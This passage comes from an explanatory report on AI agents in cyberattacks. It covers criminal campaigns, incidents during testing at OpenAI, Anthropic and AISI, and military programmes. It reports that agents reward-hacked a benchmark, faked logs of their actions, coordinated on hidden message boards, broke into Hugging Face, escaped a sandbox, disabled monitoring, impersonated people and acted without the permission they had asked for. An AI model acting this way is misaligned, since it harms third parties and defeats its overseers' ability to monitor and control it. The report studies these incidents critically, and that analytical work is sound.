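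Kelli Vanderlee, a co-author of the report, went a little further in an interview for Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, calling it the first example Google had identified of attackers using language models to find a flaw, write the exploit and use it to gain unauthorised access to organisations. Her description suggests that the break-ins worked, but Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously described a system set up to go from a published fix to "an attempted break-in".

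The exploits from exploit_agent may often have failed. After the makers of PHP, a language that runs many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online. Most did not work, and AI models had probably written many of them. exploit_agent also tries to turn patches into exploits, but Google gives no success rate, so it is unclear how much better it does.

### Was it the "first fully autonomous attack"?

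That phrase seems to come from the press. TechRadar's headline, *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, attributes it to Google, and Otto wrote that Google's analysts believed AI had run the entire attack with no human in the loop. Both Otto and NDTV quote a narrower claim from Google, that attackers had fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop for the first time".

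Finding and exploiting a flaw takes an attacker only to about the fourth of the seven stages in the kill chain. The server held scripts for some of the later stages, but a person may have had to run them, and Google's sentence does not cover them. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, writes that the company put the current threat at "Stage 5" on its scale for AI attacks, in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved.

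Google is partly to blame for the confusion because its announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), is barely more restrained than the headlines.

The word "first" is also doubtful. Vanderlee's version, the first example that Google had identified, is easier to defend. Fagerland had already said in October that the agents he watched could carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention, and some of those agents' named victims confirmed that something had happened. exploit_agent may still be the first known case of criminals automating every step from a new patch to an attack, a narrower achievement but an important one for anyone slow to install updates.

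### Who decided what

A campaign against PaperCut, an Australian print-management program, is a useful comparison with exploit_agent because it had many victims. In August 2026, an attacker began exploiting two flaws in PaperCut four days after they became public. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, reported that the attacker had used hundreds of AI agents, OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NDTV, the agents compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers belonging to 395 organisations in 48 countries and collected login credentials from 280 victims.

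The attacker went from an empty workspace to running code on a real victim's server in just under four hours. Once the wider campaign began, the agents broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise thinks the attacker probably also used AI to compile the list of targets.

| Case | Who chose the goal | Who chose the targets | Who worked out the methods | Who chose the moment of attack |
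|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations, reported August 2025 | A person | Claude, following the attacker's priorities | Claude, with methods from the attacker's file | Unclear |
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, reported November 2025 | People | People | Mostly Claude | Unclear, though people stepped in a handful of times per attempt |
| PaperCut, August 2026 | A person | AI probably compiled the list | Agents, with other hacking tools | Unclear |
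| Online shops attacked with Cairn, reported October 2026 | A person | A person, at least by type and country | Agents, after brief guidance on tactics | Agents, for each break-in |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | A person | Apparently a person, at least by country and sector | The system | The system, after a patch came out |

Attackers have handed over the choice of methods most completely. Agents get quick feedback on whether a method works, as in the exploit tests, but none on the choice of a goal. Criminals also have no obvious reason to let an agent choose the goal. Nothing in these cases suggests that an agent picked its own goal, though agents that attacked without being told to are a separate matter.

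Attackers handed over the choice of timing more recently. A person using Cairn decides when to start the campaign, but the agents decide when to try each way in. With exploit_agent, the software maker unintentionally sets the date of the attack by releasing a patch. The operator could be asleep at the time and might not know which flaw the system was using. Anyone who wanted to stop a particular attack would first have to find out that it had begun.

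The choice of target is the hardest decision for outsiders to attribute to either a person or the agents. Someone who tells agents to attack online shops in four countries has chosen targets only loosely, and the agents may decide which shops to try. Under Nayak and colleagues' definition, a system that selects from a target set in this way would be an autonomous cyber weapon if a state had authorised it, but this one isn't because a lone criminal seems to have been in charge.

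### Speed and stealth

Google's main reservation is that these tools "currently trade stealth for velocity". Agents that run without restraint send a lot of traffic and leave recognisable identifiers and traces in their code, which helps defenders detect them. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026), researchers at another security company, tracked campaigns in which agents automated intrusions across several kinds of system. Those agents also left distinct traces, and they used standard tools. Both findings are consistent with Irregular's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra's evasion score barely improved.

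How much detection matters depends on what the attacker wants. A spy who hopes to read a ministry's email for a year needs to avoid setting off an alert in the first week. A thief who wants passwords from hundreds of companies can tolerate being caught by most of them, as long as the theft is finished before they respond. Only automatic defences could have stopped the PaperCut agents during those 26 seconds.

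Vanderlee expects the greater reach of these campaigns to make up for any fall in their success rate. For example, a careful human intruder who gets into half of 20 chosen targets has 10 victims, while agents that get into 8% of 1,200 sites have about 100. The human may well have picked more valuable victims, though, and Costello thinks well-resourced state hackers still have an advantage in long, targeted operations.

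So far, attackers have mostly used agents to do familiar things faster. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said they were still targeting known, unpatched flaws. Help Net Security describes several open-source tools, originally meant for testing an organisation's own security, that can find and exploit simple flaws and adapt to the target's response. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and energy. Other attackers have used a modified version of a tool called PentAGI to look for weaknesses in organisations across Asia.

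Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The count doesn't show how attackers found the flaws, so it isn't evidence that agents caused the whole increase. For example, exploit_agent would not have added to the count, because it works from patches that are already public.

### Why the known cases may mislead

Almost all of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Google promoted its AI Threat Defense product alongside the exploit_agent findings, and Hultquist concluded that defenders would have to adopt agents of their own. NorForge, GreyNoise, Dream, Symantec and Palo Alto Networks, which employs Dekel and Fakterman, are all security companies. Such companies gain from alarming stories, but they also employ the people best placed to find real attacks. Their commercial interest is more reason to doubt how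 they describe the attacks than to doubt what they found on the servers. The Cairn case deserves the most confidence because Reuters, which sells neither security nor AI, checked part of it and some victims confirmed it.

A bigger problem is how these cases were discovered. Anthropic could see attackers who used its own model, OALABS had a compromised server to search, and Fagerland and Google found systems that their operators had left exposed. All four might have missed an attacker who ran an open-weight model on properly secured private computers. The attackers in the known cases are therefore probably more careless than average, and their agents easier to detect. We also can't tell from these cases how common such attacks are, because nobody knows how many have gone unnoticed.

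## When have AI agents attacked real systems without being told to?

In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Most of the known cases happened while AI companies or a government institute were testing the agents' hacking skills. As in the earlier cases involving criminals, people had given the agents a goal, but this time nobody wanted the attacks.

Much of the evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. When investigators say that an agent believed or wanted something, they mean that its chain of thought expressed that belief or desire. The chain of thought may leave out some of what shaped the agent's behaviour.

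### Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had caught an autonomous AI agent breaking into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

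OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, the benchmark in which an agent must use a known flaw to retrieve a secret value. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

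From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 95% of those that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with the filters that normally block hacking requests switched off. Each agent was instructed to use only the flaw it had been given and was told that any other approach would fail.

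Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the supplied flaws can't be used in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and in the process discovered they could leave messages for one another. On the evening of 8 July, one posted a request for help. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

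Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret value for any task. Submitting it would have earned them full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second check on whether they had used the intended flaw. They spent days trying to fool that check, which OpenAI had not switched on.

The agents divided up the work. Some built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack, some learned to fake records of their own actions, and others tried to find out how the scorer worked. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

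The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. The agents were looking for private records of earlier ExploitGym runs that might contain clues about the scorer. On 10 July, one agent obtained working login credentials, and the next day the agents got into the company's production servers. About 700 took part, including more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board. Early on 12 July, many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face locked the others out on 13 July.

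Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the AI agents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed linked to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. The agents also broke into cloud computing space rented by another organisation and parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

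The agents could have done much more damage. One had a key that would have let it delete machines Hugging Face was using. It decided against this on ethical grounds but kept using stolen credentials.

OpenAI had some warning before the Hugging Face breach. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. In early July, their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI paused some tests, wiped the board and investigated. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and the agents had a new board a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

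### Three organisations that Claude broke into

Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs in response to OpenAI's announcement. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into three organisations' real systems.

The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player must break into another machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where to look. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test. Anthropic had removed its usual filters and monitoring, but the models still had their safety training.

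| Model | What it did | Harm | What it did on seeing signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four runs | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of company data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package on a public registry | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company | Considered whether it was on the real internet, then decided it was still in a simulation |
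| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access to the application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but it decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It needed an email account to publish the package, and at one point it tried to raise money for a phone number to register the account. Anthropic thinks a person would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise.

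Only the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three separate incidents. The comparison is weak because each model had a different task and saw different evidence.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate depends heavily on how often the models could reach a real target, and is weak evidence of what they do when they can. Anthropic also investigated itself, although it worked with Irregular and was discussing an outside review with METR. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

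### The UK institute's turn

AISI had the same problem between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement. It was testing agents on two cyber challenges that required them to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden value. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what they can do.

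According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. The instructions did not specify what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. AISI considers this omission a possible cause of what happened.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. This split shows that Mythos 5 was more prone to this behaviour only if the two models had similar numbers of runs.

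The most serious case, according to The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?*, involved Mythos 5, which posed online as invented people, tried to mislead an engineer and tried to slip harmful code into open-source software. The attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to an extract from its technical paper that the software developer Simon Willison published on his blog (Willison, 2026).

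AISI's rate of about 8% is far higher than the one Anthropic found, but AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its rate is probably a better guide to how often agents overstep when they have a hard target, no filters and a live internet connection.

AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI was fully monitoring the agents in real time. He adds that even someone watching might not have been able to stop them.

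### Astra in a simulation

Later tests put agents in a similar position without exposing real people to harm. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes evaluations in which OpenAI's model attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. Astra created fake identities, and it sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without getting it. Socket adds that OpenAI's launch announcement presented the model as much better behaved and left out independent findings that cast doubt on that claim.

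OpenAI, however, says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Both results could be accurate, since a model might behave better in everyday programming but worse in a hacking test where the permitted route is difficult.

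Such tests are also hard to interpret because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. An agent that recognises a simulation may behave more carefully because its actions may be checked, or less carefully because no real person can get hurt.

### A gym class and a lawsuit

One case in August happened outside testing. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, and the assistant hacked the booking system. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls it Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. According to PBS, the assistant booked classes weeks further ahead than the rules allowed, removed another person from a waiting list and moved its user up a place. The harm was trivial, but the case is important because the task did not involve hacking.

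On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and what he described as a wider pattern. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 incidents public. These were cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

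The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, before the Hugging Face attack. It cites other incidents involving the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. No court has yet tested these claims, and the complaint is much weaker evidence than the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack.

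In one of the alleged incidents, on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run left its sandbox and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. If that account is right, better monitoring solved only part of the problem, because nothing stopped the run automatically.

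Agents may also be able to interfere with their own monitoring. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. This does not establish whether an agent could use such abilities to escape permanently.

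### What did the agents want?

"Without direction" could mean that the agents pursued an assigned goal by forbidden means, that they misjudged where the test ended, or that they formed aims of their own. Clearer instructions and properly sealed tests would help prevent misjudgements, but they would do much less to stop an agent that knowingly breaks a rule.

Misjudgement best explains the Mythos 5 run at Anthropic, in which the model reasoned to the wrong conclusion about where it was. It also partly explains the Opus 4.7 runs, because in two of the four the model decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. But it doesn't explain the Hugging Face attack. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task.

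Early accounts said the agents were after the answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues later examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
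| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents acted mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or records. This supports the idea that they were pursuing an assigned goal by forbidden means. But OpenAI wanted the agents to exploit a particular flaw, and many had concluded that this was impossible and were trying to get a passing score anyway. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking, which means pursuing a score instead of the success it is meant to measure.

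The figures are rough because Wijk and colleagues used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read and classify the transcripts, and had no time to check the classifications in detail. About 5% of the attackers ran on the same model, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, though the investigators say they stand by their conclusions.

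Evidence besides the classification also supports the main finding. Most of the activity on the message board in the day or so before the attack was about tricking the scorer, and the search for Hugging Face credentials began as part of that effort.

The agents helped one another, which is the best evidence that they had aims of their own. Their instructions did not mention cooperation, yet some gave up their chance of passing to gather information for the group. One had a very large budget left but agreed to end its run early after others urged it to make the sacrifice.

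The agents may simply have carried a habit from training into a setting where nobody wanted it. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to work together in some situations. The group was also still trying to pass the test. Such an aim is the agents' own only in the weak sense that no person assigned it.

The incident is also mixed evidence for Turchin and Denkenberger's argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to gain resources and survive. Two-thirds of the sampled agents wanted credentials or infrastructure that might be useful later. But the agents that volunteered for risky experiments were willing to end their own runs. Ending a run doesn't delete the model, so this isn't quite a test of self-preservation, though it suggests the agents cared more about the group's score than about continuing to operate.

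Anthropic says it saw no evidence that a model was pursuing its own goal in any of the company's three incidents. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour at OpenAI arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A hidden aim is therefore still possible, but everything in the Hugging Face attack can be explained without one.

Under the definitions used earlier, the attack was undirected because the agents broke an explicit limit on what they could attack. They also developed some of the attack code themselves, which puts the incident in the bottom right cell of the grid. The agents were not a HACCA because they relied on OpenAI's computers to keep running. The Anthropic incidents are closer to delegated operation that went wrong, because people told the models to break into something without saying where the search should end.

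### Is "going rogue" the right phrase?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the phrase "rogue AI" puts these incidents in the wrong category. The agents had been built to find exploits and placed in flawed or deliberately permissive environments. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. She worries that the phrase hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible, and thinks the more immediate danger is people deliberately equipping agents to cause harm.

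An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) adds that the language is convenient for AI companies. If the public thinks agents act on their own, it may hold the people who built them less responsible.

Mitchell's description fits the Anthropic incidents well, but it leaves out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face went beyond their instructions. OpenAI asked each agent to attack one program using one flaw, but hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Nobody asked the Australian assistant to hack anything. People can be responsible for creating the conditions for an attack even if the attack went against their instructions.

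It makes sense to say an AI agent has "gone rogue" only when it breaks a limit its operator set, or one that any reasonable operator would expect it to respect. Stuart Russell, the AI researcher, told PBS that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions not explicitly outlined in their original instructions. That is too broad, because people use agents precisely so that they don't have to spell out every action. It would cover an agent that finds a cheaper flight on a website nobody mentioned.

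The main reply to Mitchell is that the attacker's intent doesn't change the damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His company still had to find the intruder, shut it out and replace the stolen credentials, just as it would have after a criminal attack. At first, it could not tell whether a person had ordered the intrusion. Intent matters much more for preventing the next attack, because a confused agent and a cheating one need different safeguards.

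Some commentators doubted the incidents and asked whether they were a stunt to promote the developers' products, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. That seems unlikely for the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face discovered and reported it before OpenAI said anything. The suggested motive also doesn't fit AISI, which had its own incident but has no model to sell.

Bonta also rejects the "rogue AI" story, but he blames OpenAI's conduct. He called the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety, as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI support OpenAI on that point, but they don't explain why it restarted its experiments on 7 July after learning that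 its agents had communicated without permission and caused an outage.

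## What would states gain and risk by fielding such weapons?

In October 2026, the US Army chose a bid to build agents that would attack an adversary's computers when ordered to. Three months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without orders. Few plans for such a weapon are public in as much detail as the Army's, so this section starts there to examine why a government would want one.

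### ECHOTRIBBLE

The programme, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, is officially called the Agentic C2 (command and control) Framework Tool. Army Cyber Command, which leads the Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations, runs it with its own technology centre and the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a defence non-profit in Augusta, Georgia. Much of what outsiders know about its purpose comes from *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept based on documents that the Army circulated to possible contractors. One document describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. "Neutralizing" a target can mean disabling it permanently or temporarily, or deleting it.

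Other parts of the plan were on CFIC's own website. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026), written without access to the leaked documents, cites a demand on the site that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". It also cites slides posted there from a June event for vendors. In the slides' example, the tool starts on a single laptop, looks for other machines connected to it, and builds versions of itself to suit a Windows 11 PC, an Apple desktop and an iPad.

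All of this describes what the Army wants to buy. The table sets the requirements beside what software had already done.

| What the Army asks for | Where it appears | What software had done by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Move through a network and find targets without steering | Public notices | AI agents did this on simulated networks with no human defenders |
| Copy itself to different kinds of device | Public slides | Worms have copied themselves for decades, and AI agents have done so in experiments |
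| Work on networks cut off from the internet | Public web page | Stuxnet did, with fixed instructions |
| Start from triggers that operators set beforehand | Leaked documents | Stuxnet did, for one kind of target |
| Report home as little as possible | Leaked documents | Stuxnet worked without contact, but GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges |
| Delete itself afterwards, ideally before anyone notices | Leaked documents | Ordinary malware can delete itself, though traces often remain elsewhere |

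Anthropic's experiments, in the second row, showed that agents could set up a model on new hardware and spread across a network, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*. So each requirement has some precedent, but nobody has publicly shown one tool that meets them all.

The tool may not exist yet. Companies submitted 65 white papers, five companies presented to an assessment team in early October, and the team picked one on 8 October. CFIC has not named the winner. The slides list a prototype for around 23 November, about six months after the planned start of work. There was still no contract in mid-October, so six months of work would end in spring 2027 unless the company already had most of the software. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) notes that Army Cyber Command did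 not answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage.

If the tool worked as described, it would be a delegated weapon. Operators would set the triggers, and the agent would find its own way to the target. It would probably fit Nayak and colleagues' definition of an autonomous cyber weapon. Whether it would be a military AI cyber agent (MAICA) depends on whether it wrote its own attack code, which is different from building a copy of itself for an iPad.

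### Other programmes, and other states

The Army currently uses AI agents much more cautiously than its purchasing plans suggest. On 12 October, four days after the selection, the head of Army Cyber Command, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told a conference that a human in the loop safeguarded all the work of the command's agents. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command began in April with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer, and has since mapped out a full cyber protection team of agents. The agents' missions include attack as well as defence. Every day the staff ask which tasks an agent may do alone. In DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, Eubank says that no agent has yet been allowed to take risks on its own behalf.

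Both accounts can be true, since one describes how the command works now and the other what it hopes to have. But it is hard to keep a human in the loop when an agent communicates with its operators as little as possible.

Official US policy encourages fielding such weapons. The US cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to adopt agentic AI in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". Just Security reads this as a shift from treating AI as a security tool to using agents for offence too. The word "disruption" alone is thin support for that reading, but ECHOTRIBBLE suggests it is right.

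The interest also predates language-model agents. Project IKE, which grew out of a 2012 DARPA programme called Plan X, gave commanders a map of the networks they were working in and tools for planning and directing operations, but left the choice of attack to people. *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), a summary of a US government audit by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, describes an agent-based system that US Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are building. The system uses a language model to bring data from many sources into one interface, which sounds closer to IKE than to ECHOTRIBBLE.

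Most public evidence of other states' programmes comes from their hacking operations. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state group for the campaign that used Claude Code, Google found another China-linked group building its own attack framework, and Russia's APT28 used malware that called an AI model. These cases show states using agents to spy, but not whether China or Russia has ordered something like ECHOTRIBBLE. A secret programme would leave little public trace, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that neither has.

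### More attacks with fewer experts

The most practical gain is relief from a shortage of skilled people. In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022), Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment found that Russia launched an unprecedented number of cyberattacks in the first months of its full-scale invasion, but its physical weapons did "multiple orders of magnitude more damage". Its most important cyber operation, against a satellite network, disrupted Ukrainian military communications only briefly. Part of the problem was that Russia had no large standing cyber force that could sustain a high rate of attacks in a long war.

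A missile damages whatever it hits, but a cyber operation has to suit one particular target, and a single software update can ruin months of work. Caleb Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), finds that planning, reconnaissance and exploit development take up most of a campaign. AI agents have improved fastest at some of this work. How much time a military would save depends on what the agents can't speed up:

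new length ÷ old length = (1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*

Here *s* is the share of the campaign that agents can take over and *k* is how many times faster they do it. If preparation takes 80% of a campaign and agents do it ten times faster, the campaign shrinks to 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its old length, so a year's operation takes a little over three months. Even infinitely fast agents could not cut the campaign below a fifth of its old length, because commanders would still spend the same time deciding whether to attack and waiting for the right moment. A state would then feel pressure to remove people from that remaining fifth.

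States may gain more from running many operations at once than from finishing one sooner. An intelligence service has to monitor every foreign network it has entered, sometimes for years, and it has a limited number of people who can do this. If AI agents did the monitoring, the service could keep access to many more networks and would lose less when a defender removed it from one.

Speed matters most when the other side is also using agents. In spring 2026, the Army ran an exercise with technology companies on defending its networks. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the participants explored luring and manipulating an enemy's agents, and discussed which defensive processes could eventually run without human involvement. Eubank said the Army would be "more behind than we believe" if AI only helped its people do their existing jobs. He was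 talking about defence, where the argument for speed is strongest, since the PaperCut agents entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

### Out of contact, and hard to trace

An agent could also keep working where its commanders can't reach it. Stuxnet's makers had to foresee everything their code would encounter inside Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, whereas an agent could study an unfamiliar network after arriving and change its plan.

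It would need a model to do that, however, and it can't call one over the internet from an isolated network. As PROMPTSTEAL showed, even a mid-sized model takes up many gigabytes. ECHOTRIBBLE is supposed to be lightweight and to work on isolated networks, but these aims conflict. An agent small enough to go unnoticed would have to rely on a weaker model or find suitable hardware inside the target's network. It also can't cross a true air gap by itself, so a person or a device would have to carry it in. The gain is therefore likely to be largest on networks that lose contact during a war and smallest at air-gapped sites like Natanz.

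Such weapons could also make attacks easier to deny. Investigators trace attackers partly through the servers they use and the instructions they send, and an agent that decides for itself needs fewer of both. If it then deletes itself, the victim has less code to compare with earlier attacks. But as long as only two or three governments can build such a weapon, using a very capable one narrows the list of suspects. As the weapons spread, attacks would become easier to deny, but states would also be more likely to be blamed for attacks they didn't carry out.

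These advantages would help with spying and sabotage much more than with coercion, because spying and sabotage both depend on getting into a network and staying there. In a dataset of publicly attributed state cyber incidents compiled by Ryan Maness and colleagues, about 60% were espionage, 28% were disruptions, and 11% did more serious damage. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen found that cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 won political concessions only 4% of the time, usually alongside sanctions or military threats. To threaten an attack, a government has to convince its opponent that it has a way in, and an opponent who believes this will look for it.

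### The cyber dead hand

Dubber and Lazar describe a "cyber dead hand", a use that depends on autonomy. The name comes from Perimeter, a Soviet system nicknamed Dead Hand, which was meant to make nuclear retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. In the cyber version, agents would wait inside an opponent's infrastructure and strike if their own state could no longer give the order. A government that feared a surprise attack could then threaten to retaliate even if none of its commanders survived.

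The trouble is working out when to strike. An agent might treat a long silence from home as a sign that home has gone, but cables break, and defenders block connections. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that destroys the leadership, and a 1 in 100 chance of a harmless failure that looks the same to the agent. Then the chance that any given silence is real is

0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.01) ≈ 1%

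and about 99 of every 100 strikes would be mistakes. The inputs are invented, but the result holds whenever harmless failures are much more common than wars. Requiring more evidence, such as news reports of an attack, would help. Yet an agent in a foreign network sees only what that network shows it, and an opponent who found it could feed it false news or simply keep it calm.

A dead hand must also be publicized to deter anyone, but the opponent's defenders will then search for it. The original avoided this problem because it was on Soviet territory, where the other side could know about it but not remove it. An agent hidden on someone else's computers could be found and removed, so a state that relied on it could never be sure its deterrent was still there.

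### Reasons to hold back

Military commanders want a weapon to do the same thing every time. The human specialists who put the *TRITON* malware into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, apparently to cause an explosion, accidentally shut the plant down twice and gave themselves away. An AI agent could improvise around such errors or make stranger ones. William Marcellino, who studies military AI at RAND, told The Intercept that we trust a 19-year-old marine with live ammunition because the marine knows enough about the world to sense when not to fire, and that current public AI lacks that knowledge.

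Supporters could answer, as Dubber and Lazar argued, that agents follow network rules better than they interpret a battlefield. That is a fair point about getting through a network, but following its rules doesn't help an agent detect that the server it is about to disable also runs a hospital's appointments.

If an agent's mistake lets defenders catch it, they learn how it got in, and every other operation that used the same route is also at risk. A careful human operator may stay in a network for two years without touching anything, because access is more valuable than any single use of it. Agents as noisy as those criminals have used would put that access at risk.

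An autonomous weapon could also damage computers between the attacker and the target. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, asked whether an agent might pass through an American water utility because the adversary had staged its operation there, "and take that down too". Earlier cyberattacks have hurt the states behind them. NotPetya, a Russian weapon aimed at Ukraine, also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. Stuxnet's spread exposed the operation, and the Center for Public Integrity reports that this led to strict American rules requiring Cyber Command to go through several steps of approval, including high-level White House meetings, before attacking. Donald Trump replaced those rules with looser ones in 2018.

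Measures that hide an agent from its victim also tend to hide it from its owner. Nayak and colleagues use a control score that gives half its weight to override, time to intervene and later audit. An agent that rarely contacts its owner and then deletes itself would do badly on all three. If it scored zero on them, its total could not exceed 0.50, even if its designers understood it and predicted its behavior perfectly.

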